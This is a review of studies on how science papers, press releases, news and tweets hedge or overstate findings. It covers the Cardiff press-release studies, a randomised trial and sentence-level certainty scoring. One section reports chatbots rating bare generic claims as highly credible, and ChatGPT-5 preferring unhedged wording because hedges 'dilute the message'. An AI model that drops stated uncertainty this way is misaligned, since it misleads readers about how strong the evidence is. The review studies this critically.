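The mixed results on admitting gaps in knowledge look more favorable on closer inspection. The review lists seven studies with negative effects, but in four of them the only negative effect was that readers felt less certain of the finding or thought that scientists were less certain, which is what a caveat is meant to do. In another study, of 601 students, readers trusted the scientists and journalists more when news stories acknowledged the limitations of cancer research. However, five experiments with 5,633 people found that expressing uncertainty in words slightly reduced trust, while expressing it in numbers did not.

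On this evidence, expressing doubt mostly doesn't reduce credibility, except when the doubt is a disagreement among scientists. Quoting a dissenting scientist is probably more likely to reduce trust than giving a range or mentioning a small sample, but readers need to know about disagreement where it exists. Many of the experiments were small, and people's existing views often changed the outcome. In one experiment, a report that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. The review covered what people believed, trusted or intended to do after reading a message, so it doesn't show whether a cautious headline will get fewer clicks.

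### How people and models judge the reworded claims

Peters and colleagues tested smaller changes of wording in their experiment with generic, past-tense and hedged conclusions. Each participant saw every conclusion in only one of the three forms, and the hedge was either "might" or "the study suggests". Besides breadth and credibility, participants rated impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their thinking. On the five-point scale, hedged conclusions scored 0.07 of a point lower for impact than generic ones, and past-tense conclusions scored 0.05 lower. A single hedge therefore seems to put readers off very little, if at all.

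The type of reader made more difference. The 192 laypeople had at most a bachelor's degree, and the 240 experts had at least a master's or a professional degree. Peters and colleagues also gave the survey to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. The table shows how much ratings of generics differed from laypeople's ratings, in points on the same scale.

| Group | How broadly the claim applies | Credibility | Impact |
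|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. Peters and colleagues take this as a sign that knowing the field matters more than having an advanced degree. But the study had only 39 of these experts, in two groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

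The past tense is a weaker safeguard against broad readings than its overall effect suggests. Switching from a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of a claim's breadth by 0.49 of a point more than laypeople's. It lowered the two models' ratings by 0.20 and 0.28 of a point less than laypeople's. A scientist who writes "statins reduced cardiovascular events" may think the tense limits the claim to the patients in the trial, while the public and the chatbots still read it broadly. Hedges affected the models' ratings about as much as laypeople's.

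The models' high ratings may be justified. Extensive research supports some of the conclusions, such as that statins reduce cardiovascular events, and DeepSeek often cited related findings in its answers. A reader who knows that research should find the claim more credible than one who doesn't. The study didn't measure how familiar each claim was, so it can't show whether the high ratings came from knowledge or credulity. It also didn't distinguish between how broad a sentence sounds and how broadly the rater believes the finding applies. Fifty runs of one chatbot give a precise average for that chatbot, but they are not equivalent to a sample of 50 different people.

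Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Among those who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense and only 6% the bare generic. Many disliked "might", and one wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". This dislike may help explain why hedged claims scored lower on credibility, but only a third of the hedged sentences used "might", and Peters and colleagues don't report separate ratings for the two kinds of hedge.

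DeepSeek chose "suggests" in 56% of its runs and the past tense in 40%. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs and "suggests" in the rest. One of its explanations was that hedging with "might" or attributing the claim too heavily to the study can "dilute the message" for non-experts, which is much the same reason journalists leave out doubt.

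## From the paper to the press release

Journalists who report a new finding often work from a press release, the announcement that a university or journal sends them about the paper. If the release has dropped a "may", a reporter who doesn't check the paper won't know it was there. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) measured how often this happens in health research. The group, based at Cardiff University, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers they described, and 668 related news stories. The group could then see whether an overstated claim first appeared in the release or in the news.

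### The seven-step scale

The researchers graded each main claim by its causal strength. Most of their examples are about wine and cancer:

| Step | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement about a relationship | |
| 2 | Statement that there is no relationship | "Drinking wine does not affect cancer risk" (invented) |
| 3 | Correlational | "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" |
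| 4 | Ambiguous | "Drinking wine linked to cancer risk" |
| 5 | Conditional causal | "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" |
| 6 | Can cause | "Drinking wine can increase cancer risk" |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" |

The coders read the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story, where writers usually put the main claim. In papers, they read the abstract and the discussion. If a text made both a weaker and a stronger statement, the coders counted the stronger one. They called a release or story exaggerated when its claim was higher on the scale than the paper's.

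In the invented survey of Danish office workers, the abstract and discussion both say that evening walking "may lengthen" sleep (step 5). The press release says that a walk "can help people sleep longer" (step 6), and the headline says that walks "give you" a longer night's sleep (step 7). The press release and the headline would both count as exaggerated.

The test does not count overstatement that is already in the paper, so Sumner and colleagues expected their figures to be too low. They chose the test because they were not experts in every field and could not judge what each study's evidence justified.

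The scale also measures only one kind of change. It has no separate steps for "suggests" and "shows", and a release that generalizes from Danish office workers to "people" stays on the same step. The coders recorded caveats separately.

The middle of the scale may be finer than it needs to be. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that readers don't consistently rank "might", "linked to" and "associated with" in any order, though they see "can cause" and plain causal statements as stronger. Most readers therefore don't notice when a release changes "associated with" to "might increase", even though the change is two steps up the scale.

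### University press releases and the news

Of the 462 releases, 182 made claims about correlational studies, in which researchers observe people without assigning them to do anything. In 60 of these (33%), the main claim was causally stronger than the paper's. The share fell to 19% when the group later merged the three steps that readers don't tell apart, so a good part of the original 33% came from changes that may not matter much to the public.

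When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release did not.

The researchers summarize this gap as an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. After an overstated release, the odds of an overstated story were 81 to 19, or about 4.3. After an accurate release, they were 18 to 82, or about 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 51. An overstated story was four and a half times as likely after an overstated release (81% versus 18%), not 20 times as likely.

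By the same figures, roughly seven in ten overstated stories followed a release that had already overstated the finding. Overstated releases led to 92 stories, about 75 of which were overstated, and accurate releases led to 169 stories, about 30 of which were overstated. In those 30 or so, the journalists seem to have added the overstatement themselves. In about 17 other stories, though, journalists were more cautious than the overstated release they followed.

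The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news stories is a correlation. Some papers may be easy to overstate, so that a press officer and a journalist who read the same paper would separately make the same mistake. Sumner and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because other research and the quotes and study details in their own sample suggest that journalists rely heavily on press releases.

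Scientists share the blame with press officers for exaggerated press releases. Scientists usually help draft their university's releases and approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey by the Cardiff group, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases had been exaggerated.

The group also looked at scope, though only for studies of animals, cells or computer simulations. In 36% of the releases about such studies, the main claim implied more about humans than the paper did. When a release did this, 86% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not.

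### Journal releases and caveats

Many journals issue their own press releases. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner and colleagues applied the same method to 534 releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 164 releases about correlational studies, 21% overstated causation, compared with 33% of the university releases. News stories were again more likely to overstate causation when the release did (80%) than when the release was accurate (26%).

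The lower rate for journal releases is a little surprising, because scientists tend to be less involved in writing them. If scientists were restraining press officers, university releases should have been more careful. Sumner and colleagues suggest that universities compete harder for attention, whereas reporters already follow the big journals' publication dates.

Caveats were rare, so the group combined the university and journal releases to study them. Only 62 of 428 releases about correlational studies (14%) included a caveat about causation. One university release reported that bowel cancer is less common in people with high levels of vitamin D, and warned that such people may just be healthier in general.

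When a release had a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. (The paper's abstract gives the odds ratio as 9.5, but its results section gives 7.6, which fits the percentages.) So journalists don't ignore caveats altogether, but they left them out of more than half the stories whose releases had one. Exaggerated releases were no more likely than others to contain caveats, so the caveats didn't serve to balance strong claims.

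### Does caution cost coverage?

The Cardiff figures give little evidence that caution deters journalists, although press officers may leave it out because they expect it to. Among university releases, 57% of those that overstated causation got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider for journal releases (66% compared with 49%) but was also not statistically significant. Releases with a caveat about causation got news coverage more often than those without (63% compared with 47%). This doesn't show that caveats attract journalists, because press officers may have added them mainly to stories they already expected to do well.

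Experiments can rule out that explanation. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues gave people shortened press releases, presented as news stories, with and without caveats. Readers thought the researchers sounded more cautious when there was a caveat, but found the stories just as interesting. The group then set up a mock newsroom in which journalism students decided which releases to publish. Neither a caveat nor a hedge in the headline changed how newsworthy the students found a release, and students who rejected a release rarely mentioned its caveat. Working journalists might choose differently, because they have editors and competitors to worry about.

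In one study of real news coverage, Dutch researchers using an adapted Cardiff method did find that exaggerated press releases were about 1.5 times as likely to be picked up, although the confidence interval (1.02 to 2.04) only just excluded no difference.

### Other samples

Leiden University's *Exaggeration in medical news starts with the press release* (2018) describes this Dutch study, which covered 129 press releases from 2015 and 185 news stories. The study found exaggerated conclusions or causal claims in 20% of the releases and 29% of the stories. Exaggeration in the news was even more strongly linked to exaggeration in the releases than in Britain: 92% of stories were exaggerated when the release was, and 6% when it was not. The university's summary says this made exaggerated news 16 times more likely. This is a ratio of percentages, so it isn't comparable with the British odds ratio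 of 20. The Dutch odds ratio would be about 180.

One of the Dutch papers reported that men who still had a creative job later in life were less likely to develop Parkinson's disease. In the media, this became a claim that a creative job can protect against the disease. One of the researchers later told the newspaper *De Volkskrant* that cause and effect might run the other way.

The Cardiff group also repeated its study. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues examined 348 releases that the same 20 universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time, two people coded every text. The results for causal claims were almost the same as before. Of the releases about correlational studies, 27% overstated the causal claim. News stories did so 82% of the time when the release was overstated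 and 16% of the time when it was accurate.

The original study's result for a third measure, exaggerated health advice, did not replicate. In 2011, news stories were much more likely to exaggerate advice when the press release had done so, but in the new sample they were not. Bratton and colleagues attribute this to the definition of exaggerated advice. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much, and the coders had to count that warning as exaggeration because the paper gave no such advice.

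All these studies relied on people reading each text, which limited them to a few hundred releases. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, trained language models to label sentences as correlational, conditionally causal or directly causal. They applied the models to 6,244 releases from 2008 to 2020 about observational studies whose abstracts drew only correlational conclusions. They counted a release as exaggerated only if it made a direct causal claim, including claims with "can", and found that 22% did. The rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journals, so the difference the Cardiff group found in 2011 wasn't peculiar to that year or to Britain. However, they compared releases only with the abstracts' conclusions, so they would have missed any causal claim the scientists made in a paper's discussion section.

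A more recent study found a higher rate, but its method is cruder. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 university releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people exposed to repeated blows to the head. They gave each causal term 0, 1 or 2 points for strength and averaged the points in each text. By this measure, 39 of the releases (64%) used stronger wording than the abstract, while eight were markedly more cautious. The score ignores context, so "does not cause" would earn the same 2 points as "causes", and the release with the largest gap contained only one scored term. The study is therefore weak evidence that releases about the disease are worse than others.

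### Quotes from outside experts

A journalist who phones a scientist outside the study might catch an overstated claim. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, using the British news stories from 2011 and the Dutch ones from 2015. They found that only about 7% of stories in either country had a new quote from an independent expert.

Of the stories that quoted an outside expert, 13% exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 28% of those that didn't. The odds ratio was 2.6, but only 46 stories quoted an outside expert, and just six of those exaggerated the claim. New quotes in general, most of them from the study's own authors, made no difference (28% of stories with a new quote exaggerated, as did 26% of those without).

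Something other than the expert may have kept the claims in check, because reporters with time to find an independent source probably also have time to read the paper. The coding may also miss some of the benefit of quoting an expert, because it counts only each story's strongest causal statement. When the BBC reported a link between chocolate and heart health, it quoted a dietician from the British Heart Foundation who said that the research was no reason to advise people to eat lots of chocolate. A quote like that can change how readers understand a story without changing its score.

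### Did press officers become more careful?

The 2014 paper got a lot of attention from press officers, and Bratton and colleagues wanted to know whether the officers had changed their habits. They compared releases from the six months after the paper's publication with releases from the same months a year earlier. They removed the dates so that the coders wouldn't know which period a text came from, and left out papers that had already made causal claims. Overstatement in releases fell from 28% to 13%.

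The paper may not have caused the drop. The rate in 2011, measured in a similar way, was 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high. The confidence interval for 2014 was also wide, from 16% to 45%. Yu and colleagues found no sharp drop around that time in their much larger sample, only a slow decline since 2010.

Overstatement in the news also fell, from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that the news should change less than the releases. About 70% of stories were overstated after an overstated release, and about 15% after an accurate one. If releases directly shape the news, a fall from 28% to 13% in overstated releases should therefore reduce overstated stories from about 30% to 22%. The observed drop was close to this, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from no change.

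### A randomised trial

The way to find out whether releases really shape the news is to change some of them at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did this with 312 health releases from nine British press offices, which sent in their drafts just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

- Wording (64 releases): they suggested changes to make the headline and main claims fit the evidence. Claims from observational studies got "may", "might" or "associated with", while claims from experiments could be plainly causal.
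- Statement (79 releases): they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause. For an observational study, this was a caveat.
- Both (80 releases): they suggested both kinds of change.
- Control (89 releases): they suggested swapping an unimportant word for a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to then examined 2,257 news items from newspapers, websites and broadcasters.

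Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. The first compared the groups as randomised, whether or not the press offices accepted the suggestions. The second grouped the published releases by what they said. This shows what journalists were responding to, but it gives up the randomisation and so provides only another correlation.

| Share of news with | Change suggested | No change suggested | Release had the feature | Release lacked the feature |
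|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that fits the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that fits the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about whether the study shows cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, the difference was statistically significant for headlines but not for main claims or statements about cause. The suggestions had no detectable effect on whether a release got coverage.

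The trial was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts were cautious when they arrived, perhaps because the offices that volunteered were already changing their habits. The press offices also turned down many of the suggested wording changes. Main claims fitted the evidence in 91% of releases in the groups that received suggestions and in 82% of the others.

A calculation like the one for the 2014 and 2015 releases shows how little the trial could have detected. News claims fitted the evidence 28 percentage points more often when the release's claims did. If the releases caused that whole gap, a 9-point difference between the groups' releases should produce a difference of about 2.5 points in the news. The trial found 2. For statements about cause, the same calculation predicts between 4 and 5 points, and the trial found 5. The results are therefore consistent with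 releases shaping the news, but also with no effect.

The significant result for headlines is less convincing than it looks. The press offices accepted only nine of the suggested headline changes, and the improvement came entirely from the group that received both kinds of suggestion. In that group, 62% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that received only wording suggestions.

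### Where the caution disappears

The correlational studies show that news stories based on a release usually make the same causal claim as the release, whether or not that claim is stronger than the paper's. For these stories, most of the overstatement beyond the paper was already in the release. The trial was meant to show that changing the release would change the news, but it provides only slight support for that. The idea is still plausible because journalists read releases and often copy from them.

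Caveats followed a different pattern from causal wording. Few of the 2011 releases included a caveat, and journalists often dropped the ones that did. In the trial, where caveats were much more common in releases, only 20% of the resulting stories included a statement about cause, compared with 46% in the earlier study. The two studies covered different news outlets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Sumner and colleagues had warned in 2016 that journalists might ignore caveats more often if caveats became common.

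Some of the overstatement comes from the papers themselves. Bratton and colleagues found that about 40% of the observational papers in their 2014 and 2015 sample already made causal claims in the abstract or discussion. By their figures, for every 100 such papers, press releases would add a causal claim to roughly 12 of the other 60. If each release led to one story, journalists would add a causal claim to about 8 of the remaining 48 and tone down about 4 of the 12 overstated releases. The causal claims in the papers were not necessarily all wrong, since large and repeated observational studies can sometimes support a causal conclusion. Still, the step from paper to release may account for less of the overstatement than readers might infer from the headline figures.

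Nearly all of this evidence comes from health research, and most of it is about causal wording, so it can't show how often releases drop hedges from non-causal claims, such as the age of a fossil. In other fields, releases may add tentative language. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found more speculation in press releases and newspaper articles than in the papers they covered. As in the magazine piece on hibernating bears, such extra hedges don't make the main finding sound less certain.

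## Whether news sounds more certain than papers

The studies of press releases found that health news often claims more than the science behind it. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), which compared individual sentences, seems to contradict them. It matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in American news stories, and the news versions were less certain. Both results could be right, because the researchers measured different kinds of qualification and compared the news with different parts of the paper.

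### Scoring a sentence for certainty

Pei and Jurgens started with 128,942 pairs of news stories and the papers they covered. A program took the sentences in each abstract that reported a result or conclusion, and the text in each news story that followed a phrase such as "found that" or "suggests that". It then matched findings from the two texts that shared enough words to be about the same thing. The researchers checked 70 of these matches by hand, and 63 were correct.

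They also needed a way to rate thousands of sentences as a person would. They trained annotators to rate about 1,550 findings on a six-point scale from uncertain to certain, then used the ratings to train SciBERT, a small language model already trained on scientific papers. The best version's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. That is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of findings, but not for judging a single sentence.

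The annotators also marked which parts of a finding sounded certain or uncertain. Pei and Jurgens distinguish six such aspects:

- Number is certainty about a quantity. "Approximately 250 individuals" is uncertain.
- Extent is certainty about a proportion or the size of a change. "Mainly composed of agate" is uncertain.
- Probability is certainty that something happens or that two things are related. "Could possibly cure cancer" is uncertain.
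- Framing is how the writers present their own judgement. "We suspect" is uncertain, and "we conclude" is certain.
- Condition is certainty about something the finding depends on, such as whether a medicine "can be made shelf-stable".
- Suggestion is certainty about what people should do next. "Patients probably need more medicine" is uncertain.

Findings got much lower ratings for overall certainty when the probability or suggestion was uncertain, but an uncertain number or extent made little difference. A journalist who changes "31.4%" to "roughly 30%" adds a hedge without making the finding sound much less certain.

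### What a count of hedges misses

The number of hedges in a finding correlated with its rated certainty at only 0.55, so hedge counts account for about 30% of the variation in ratings (0.55 squared).

One annotated sentence is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." It contains none of the hedges on the researchers' list, but the annotators gave it 1.5, close to the bottom of the scale. Another sentence, about liquid-repellent surfaces, contains four listed hedges and scored 4.0. Two of the four are the word "apparent" in "apparent contact angle", which is the name of a measurement and expresses no doubt.

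Even 0.55 may be too high for ordinary text, because Pei and Jurgens chose their first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge, whereas most findings contain none. The predictions of a simple model they built, based only on how often each hedge occurred, had no relationship with the human ratings.

Hedge counts also miss most caveats, such as a remark that the sample was small. A trained scorer does better when the caveat is in the sentence it is rating, but it misses one that comes three paragraphs later.

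### A difference of 0.03 of a point

After allowing for field, journal, sentence length and readability, Pei and Jurgens found that news findings scored 0.03 points lower than abstract findings on the six-point certainty scale (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.05). Lowering one finding in 32 by a single point would produce the same difference. It is statistically significant mainly because the sample is large.

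The headline of the University of Michigan's press release, *Journalists tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims, U-M study shows*, omits how small the difference was. The study is better evidence that news and abstracts sound about equally certain on average than that journalists temper claims. Journalists may still have changed the certainty of individual findings, since increases and decreases would cancel out in the average.

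Pei and Jurgens print 15 matched pairs, which they call a random sample. All 15 news versions contain "may" or "might", and none of the abstract versions do. If that were typical, the average difference would surely be much larger than 0.03, so these pairs probably make journalists look more cautious than they were.

In these pairs, a news finding can score lower on certainty for several reasons. Sometimes the journalist added a hedge. One abstract states that being bullied "increases the risk" of parasomnias (sleep disorders such as sleepwalking), and the news story says it "may increase the risk". In other pairs, the hedge belongs to a claim that isn't in the matched abstract sentence. A story about Kenyan runners reports without a hedge that they keep the oxygen supply to their brains stable, then adds that this "may contribute to their success". Another pair is mismatched, because the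 news finding is that long-term use of certain stomach medicines may increase the risk of hip fracture, but the abstract found a higher risk only with short-term use. Scoring certainty alone would count all three as journalistic caution.

### Pairs that people rated

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, relied on human ratings for both sentences in each pair. They took the pairs from SPICED, a collection of 6,000 sentence pairs from papers, news stories and tweets. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) introduced SPICED in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. Each pair has a score from 1 to 5 for how similar the information in the two sentences is. Wührl and colleagues chose about 800 pairs that scored above 4, from medicine, biology, psychology and computer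 science.

People with a degree in a relevant subject then rated the certainty of each sentence on a four-step scale. The instructions used sunscreen as an example:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Uncertain | Sunscreen might prevent skin cancer. |
| Somewhat uncertain | Sunscreen could prevent skin cancer. |
| Somewhat certain | Sunscreen can prevent skin cancer. |
| Certain | Sunscreen prevents skin cancer. |

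The certainty label changed between the paper and the report in 60% of pairs. It rose in 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. The most common change was from "somewhat certain" to "certain", such as replacing "can prevent" with "prevents".

Larger changes were rarer and more balanced. When the researchers merged the middle labels with their neighbours, 15% of the certain findings became uncertain and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. Most findings were certain to begin with, so more findings became uncertain than certain.

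The 60% figure is probably too high for science reporting in general. Wührl and colleagues left out pairs with almost identical wording, which are the least likely to change in certainty. The raters also often disagreed about how certain the same sentence was, with agreement averaging only 0.20 (0 is chance). Combining three people's ratings reduces this problem, but some of the apparent changes must still come from differences between raters rather than between texts.

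Random rating errors should produce about as many rises as falls, so the gap between 33% and 27% is more informative than the total. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence that reports sound a little surer than papers overall, the opposite of what Pei and Jurgens found.

The results for scope are clearer. The raters judged the news version to be more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and less general in 28.5%. For tweets, which have little room for details such as who took part in a study, the figures were 67.4% and 16.5%. The raters agreed with each other as little about scope as about certainty, but rating errors are unlikely to produce such lopsided results.

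Wührl and colleagues then trained models on these ratings and applied them to 35,150 findings in news stories and 72,032 in tweets. By the models' labels, the vast majority of tweets sounded more certain than the papers, and the news did so to a lesser extent. The human raters, however, had found that certainty rose in 33% of both news stories and tweets. When the researchers checked the models against new human labels, about a quarter of the models' "certain" labels did not match. The result for tweets therefore needs confirmation.

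### Causal language in the most shared stories

Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, found a much larger shift than either of these studies. They examined the health research that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, a sample of 50 papers and 64 news articles about them. Two reviewers trained in causal inference rated the causal language in each paper and news article as weak, moderate or strong, and a third made the final decision.

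The news article used stronger causal language than the paper in 55% of cases, equally strong language in 39% and weaker in 6%. The reviewers also judged the causal language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers themselves and 48% of the news articles.

These articles spread the furthest, and people may prefer to share bold claims. Haber and colleagues say their study doesn't support the conclusion that the media systematically overstate findings. Their result is better evidence of what people saw on social media than of how journalists usually write.

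Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared 23 press releases about the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories based on them, and found no general shift towards stronger claims. Earlier studies had criticized journalists for writing about genes as if they settled a person's fate, but this study found no clear tendency for the news to do so more than the releases did. Missing details and simplifications such as "fat gene" were already in the releases. Since the study compared the news with releases and not with papers, the result fits the Cardiff group's finding that much of the overstatement in news comes from the release.

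### Abstracts as a baseline

Pei and Jurgens compared news only with abstracts, which often sound more certain than the rest of the paper. To test whether this matters, Wright and colleagues used a model to find 1.1 million pairs of matching findings in 26,784 news stories and the full text of 12,147 papers. They scored the pairs with Pei and Jurgens's model and with another that rates the strength of causal claims.

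News was again less certain than abstracts and made weaker claims. But this didn't hold when news was compared with findings from the rest of the paper, and news was more certain than findings in limitations sections. Thelwall's ratings of abstracts and discussions are consistent with this. At least part of the apparent caution in news therefore comes from comparing it with abstracts.

The comparison with limitations sections doesn't show that journalists turn caveats into firm claims. There were about 41 pairs for every news story, so the same news sentence could be matched with one sentence from the abstract and another from the limitations section. A journalist who reports that walkers slept longer is retelling the main result, even if the closest match in the limitations section is a caveat that they may have slept longer for other reasons. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that scientists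 may write differently in different sections.

The choice of baseline also can't explain the overstated causal claims, because the Cardiff group compared them with the strongest statement in each paper's abstract or discussion.

### Cutting off "suggests that"

The way Pei and Jurgens extracted findings could also have affected their result. When a news story says "The study suggests that evening walks lengthen sleep", their program keeps only "evening walks lengthen sleep". Removing "suggests that" makes the journalist look surer, but the program also removes "shows that" and "discovered that", which makes the journalist look less sure. Sentences from abstracts stayed whole, so "we demonstrate that" could still make an abstract look more certain. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

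The extraction does undermine one of their more specific results. They found that news was less likely than abstracts to express the scientists' own doubts, and suggested that journalists leave these doubts out to make the work seem objective. But the program had deleted phrases such as "the researchers suggest that" from the news before anyone scored it.

Choosing sentences by their reporting verbs also excludes news sentences that state a finding directly, such as "Evening walks lengthen sleep," because they have no such verb. These sentences are probably among the most certain in the news, and Pei and Jurgens acknowledge that their method may miss them.

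None of this can be the whole explanation, because Wright and colleagues still found news less certain than abstracts, even though they kept whole sentences and didn't require a reporting verb. However, they used the same scoring model, whose training examples of news were the clipped sentences.

Pei and Jurgens also removed every news paragraph that contained a quotation, in case scientists' doubts about their own work affected the scores. That makes sense for studying journalists' own words, but many caveats appear in quotations. In *Scientific Uncertainty in the Press* (2018), Smith, Boraud and colleagues examined 426 newspaper articles about 40 early biomedical findings, such as a first report linking a gene to depression. Only 91 of the articles (21%) mentioned that other researchers needed to confirm the result, and about four in five of those put the warning in a quotation from one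 of the study's authors or another expert. Pei and Jurgens's method would have removed most of these warnings.

### Regression to the mean

Some findings would be stated with more or less certainty in the news even if journalists had no preference for caution or boldness. If newspapers stated every finding at about 4 on the six-point scale, findings that scientific papers stated at 5 would fall and those stated at 3 would rise. Rating errors have a similar effect. If a sentence got the top score partly by mistake, its counterpart will probably score lower. This tendency for extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones is called regression to the mean.

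Journalists seem to write at a fairly steady level of certainty. Pei and Jurgens found that abstracts sounded surer when they came from less-cited journals or had more authors, but news about these papers did not. If so, the findings that papers stated most firmly would tend to sound less certain in the news, and the most tentative ones would tend to sound more certain.

This could explain why, in Wührl and colleagues' data, the share of certain findings that became uncertain in the news was similar to the share of uncertain findings that became certain. It could also help explain why news sounds less certain than abstracts but more certain than limitations sections. It explains Haber and colleagues' results poorly. In their data, 50% of the papers used weak causal language but only 17% of the news articles did, while strong causal language rose from 20% to 44%, so the shift wasn't just towards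 the middle.

### Fields and outlets

Most research on exaggeration covers health, whereas Pei and Jurgens covered many fields. This difference doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because health reporting was not unusually prone to adding certainty in Wührl and colleagues' ratings. Certainty rose least often in medicine (29.1% of pairs), with similar rates in biology and psychology, and most often in computer science (43.5%).

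Computer science papers don't seem especially tentative. If they were, certainty would have had more room to rise in the news. James and colleagues applied Pei and Jurgens's six aspects of certainty to machine-learning papers and found that overstated claims sounded more certain about probability, extent and number. The figure for computer science may also be unreliable, because it comes from only 168 pairs and the raters agreed least about that field.

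Differences between outlets may matter more. Using SPICED, Wright and colleagues found that science magazines and press releases stayed closer to the paper's content than general news did. But they measured all changes in information, so the result doesn't show that general news adds certainty. Writing for specialists doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* found that the news pages of the official journal for German physicians also presented correlations as causes, about as often as earlier studies had found in general news.

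In Smith and colleagues' sample, about 36% of American articles mentioned the need for confirmation, compared with 3% of British ones. Only 17% of American headlines were exaggerated, compared with 59% of British ones. Pei and Jurgens used only American outlets, while the Cardiff group studied British press releases and the news about them, so some of their disagreement may reflect differences between the two countries' newspapers. However, many of the most shared articles in Haber and colleagues' study came from CBS News and the *New York Times*, so American outlets publish overstated causal claims too.

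### Cautious wording for a bigger claim

The most convincing explanation is that a journalist can add a hedge and strengthen the claim in the same sentence. In an example from Wührl and colleagues, a paper reported that adolescents whose fathers talked to them about their weight were more likely to diet or control their weight in unhealthy ways. The news reported that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. "Could" makes the news version less certain, but that version also turns a correlation into a cause and extends a finding about fathers to parents in general.

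Pei and Jurgens's model would probably score this as a drop in certainty, but on the Cardiff group's seven-step scale it would be an exaggeration of two steps. The two methods can therefore give opposite results for the same sentence without either being wrong.

One of the pairs that Pei and Jurgens print follows the same pattern. The abstract states that inflated praise makes children with low self-esteem less likely to seek challenges. The news story states that high praise "may be more harmful than helpful" for these children. The journalist added "may" but also replaced a specific effect with harm in general.

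The measures of scope and causal language changed in a more consistent direction than the ratings of certainty:

| What changed, and where | Stronger or broader than the paper | Same | Weaker or narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, news and tweets (Wührl and colleagues) | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Generality, news (Wührl and colleagues) | 42.5% | 29% | 28.5% |
| Generality, tweets (Wührl and colleagues) | 67.4% | 16.1% | 16.5% |
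| Causal language, most shared articles (Haber and colleagues) | 55% | 39% | 6% |

It isn't clear how much of the conflict this explains. Wührl and colleagues counted how often certainty and generality rose together (146 pairs), but not how often a hedge accompanied a stronger causal claim. Some of these changes may also matter little to readers, who don't consistently rank "might" above "associated with".

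### Which qualifications are lost

Reports most consistently lose qualifications about scope, especially on social media. Haber and colleagues' reviewers found that 58% of the most shared articles misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population. That figure includes mistakes of all kinds, but it suggests that articles often lose details about what the researchers studied and in whom.

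News stories present correlations as causes less often. Wührl and colleagues found that the news presented 14.2% of findings as causal when the paper had reported only a correlation or no relationship. The rate was much higher among the most shared health stories, and among stories based on a press release that had already made that change.

Caveats are rare in the news, but it is harder to tell how often journalists removed them. Smith and colleagues didn't report whether the original papers included a call for confirmation, so some of the warnings missing from the news may not have been in the papers either. The trial by Adams and colleagues provides better evidence of loss, since most stories left out the statement about cause even when the press release had one.

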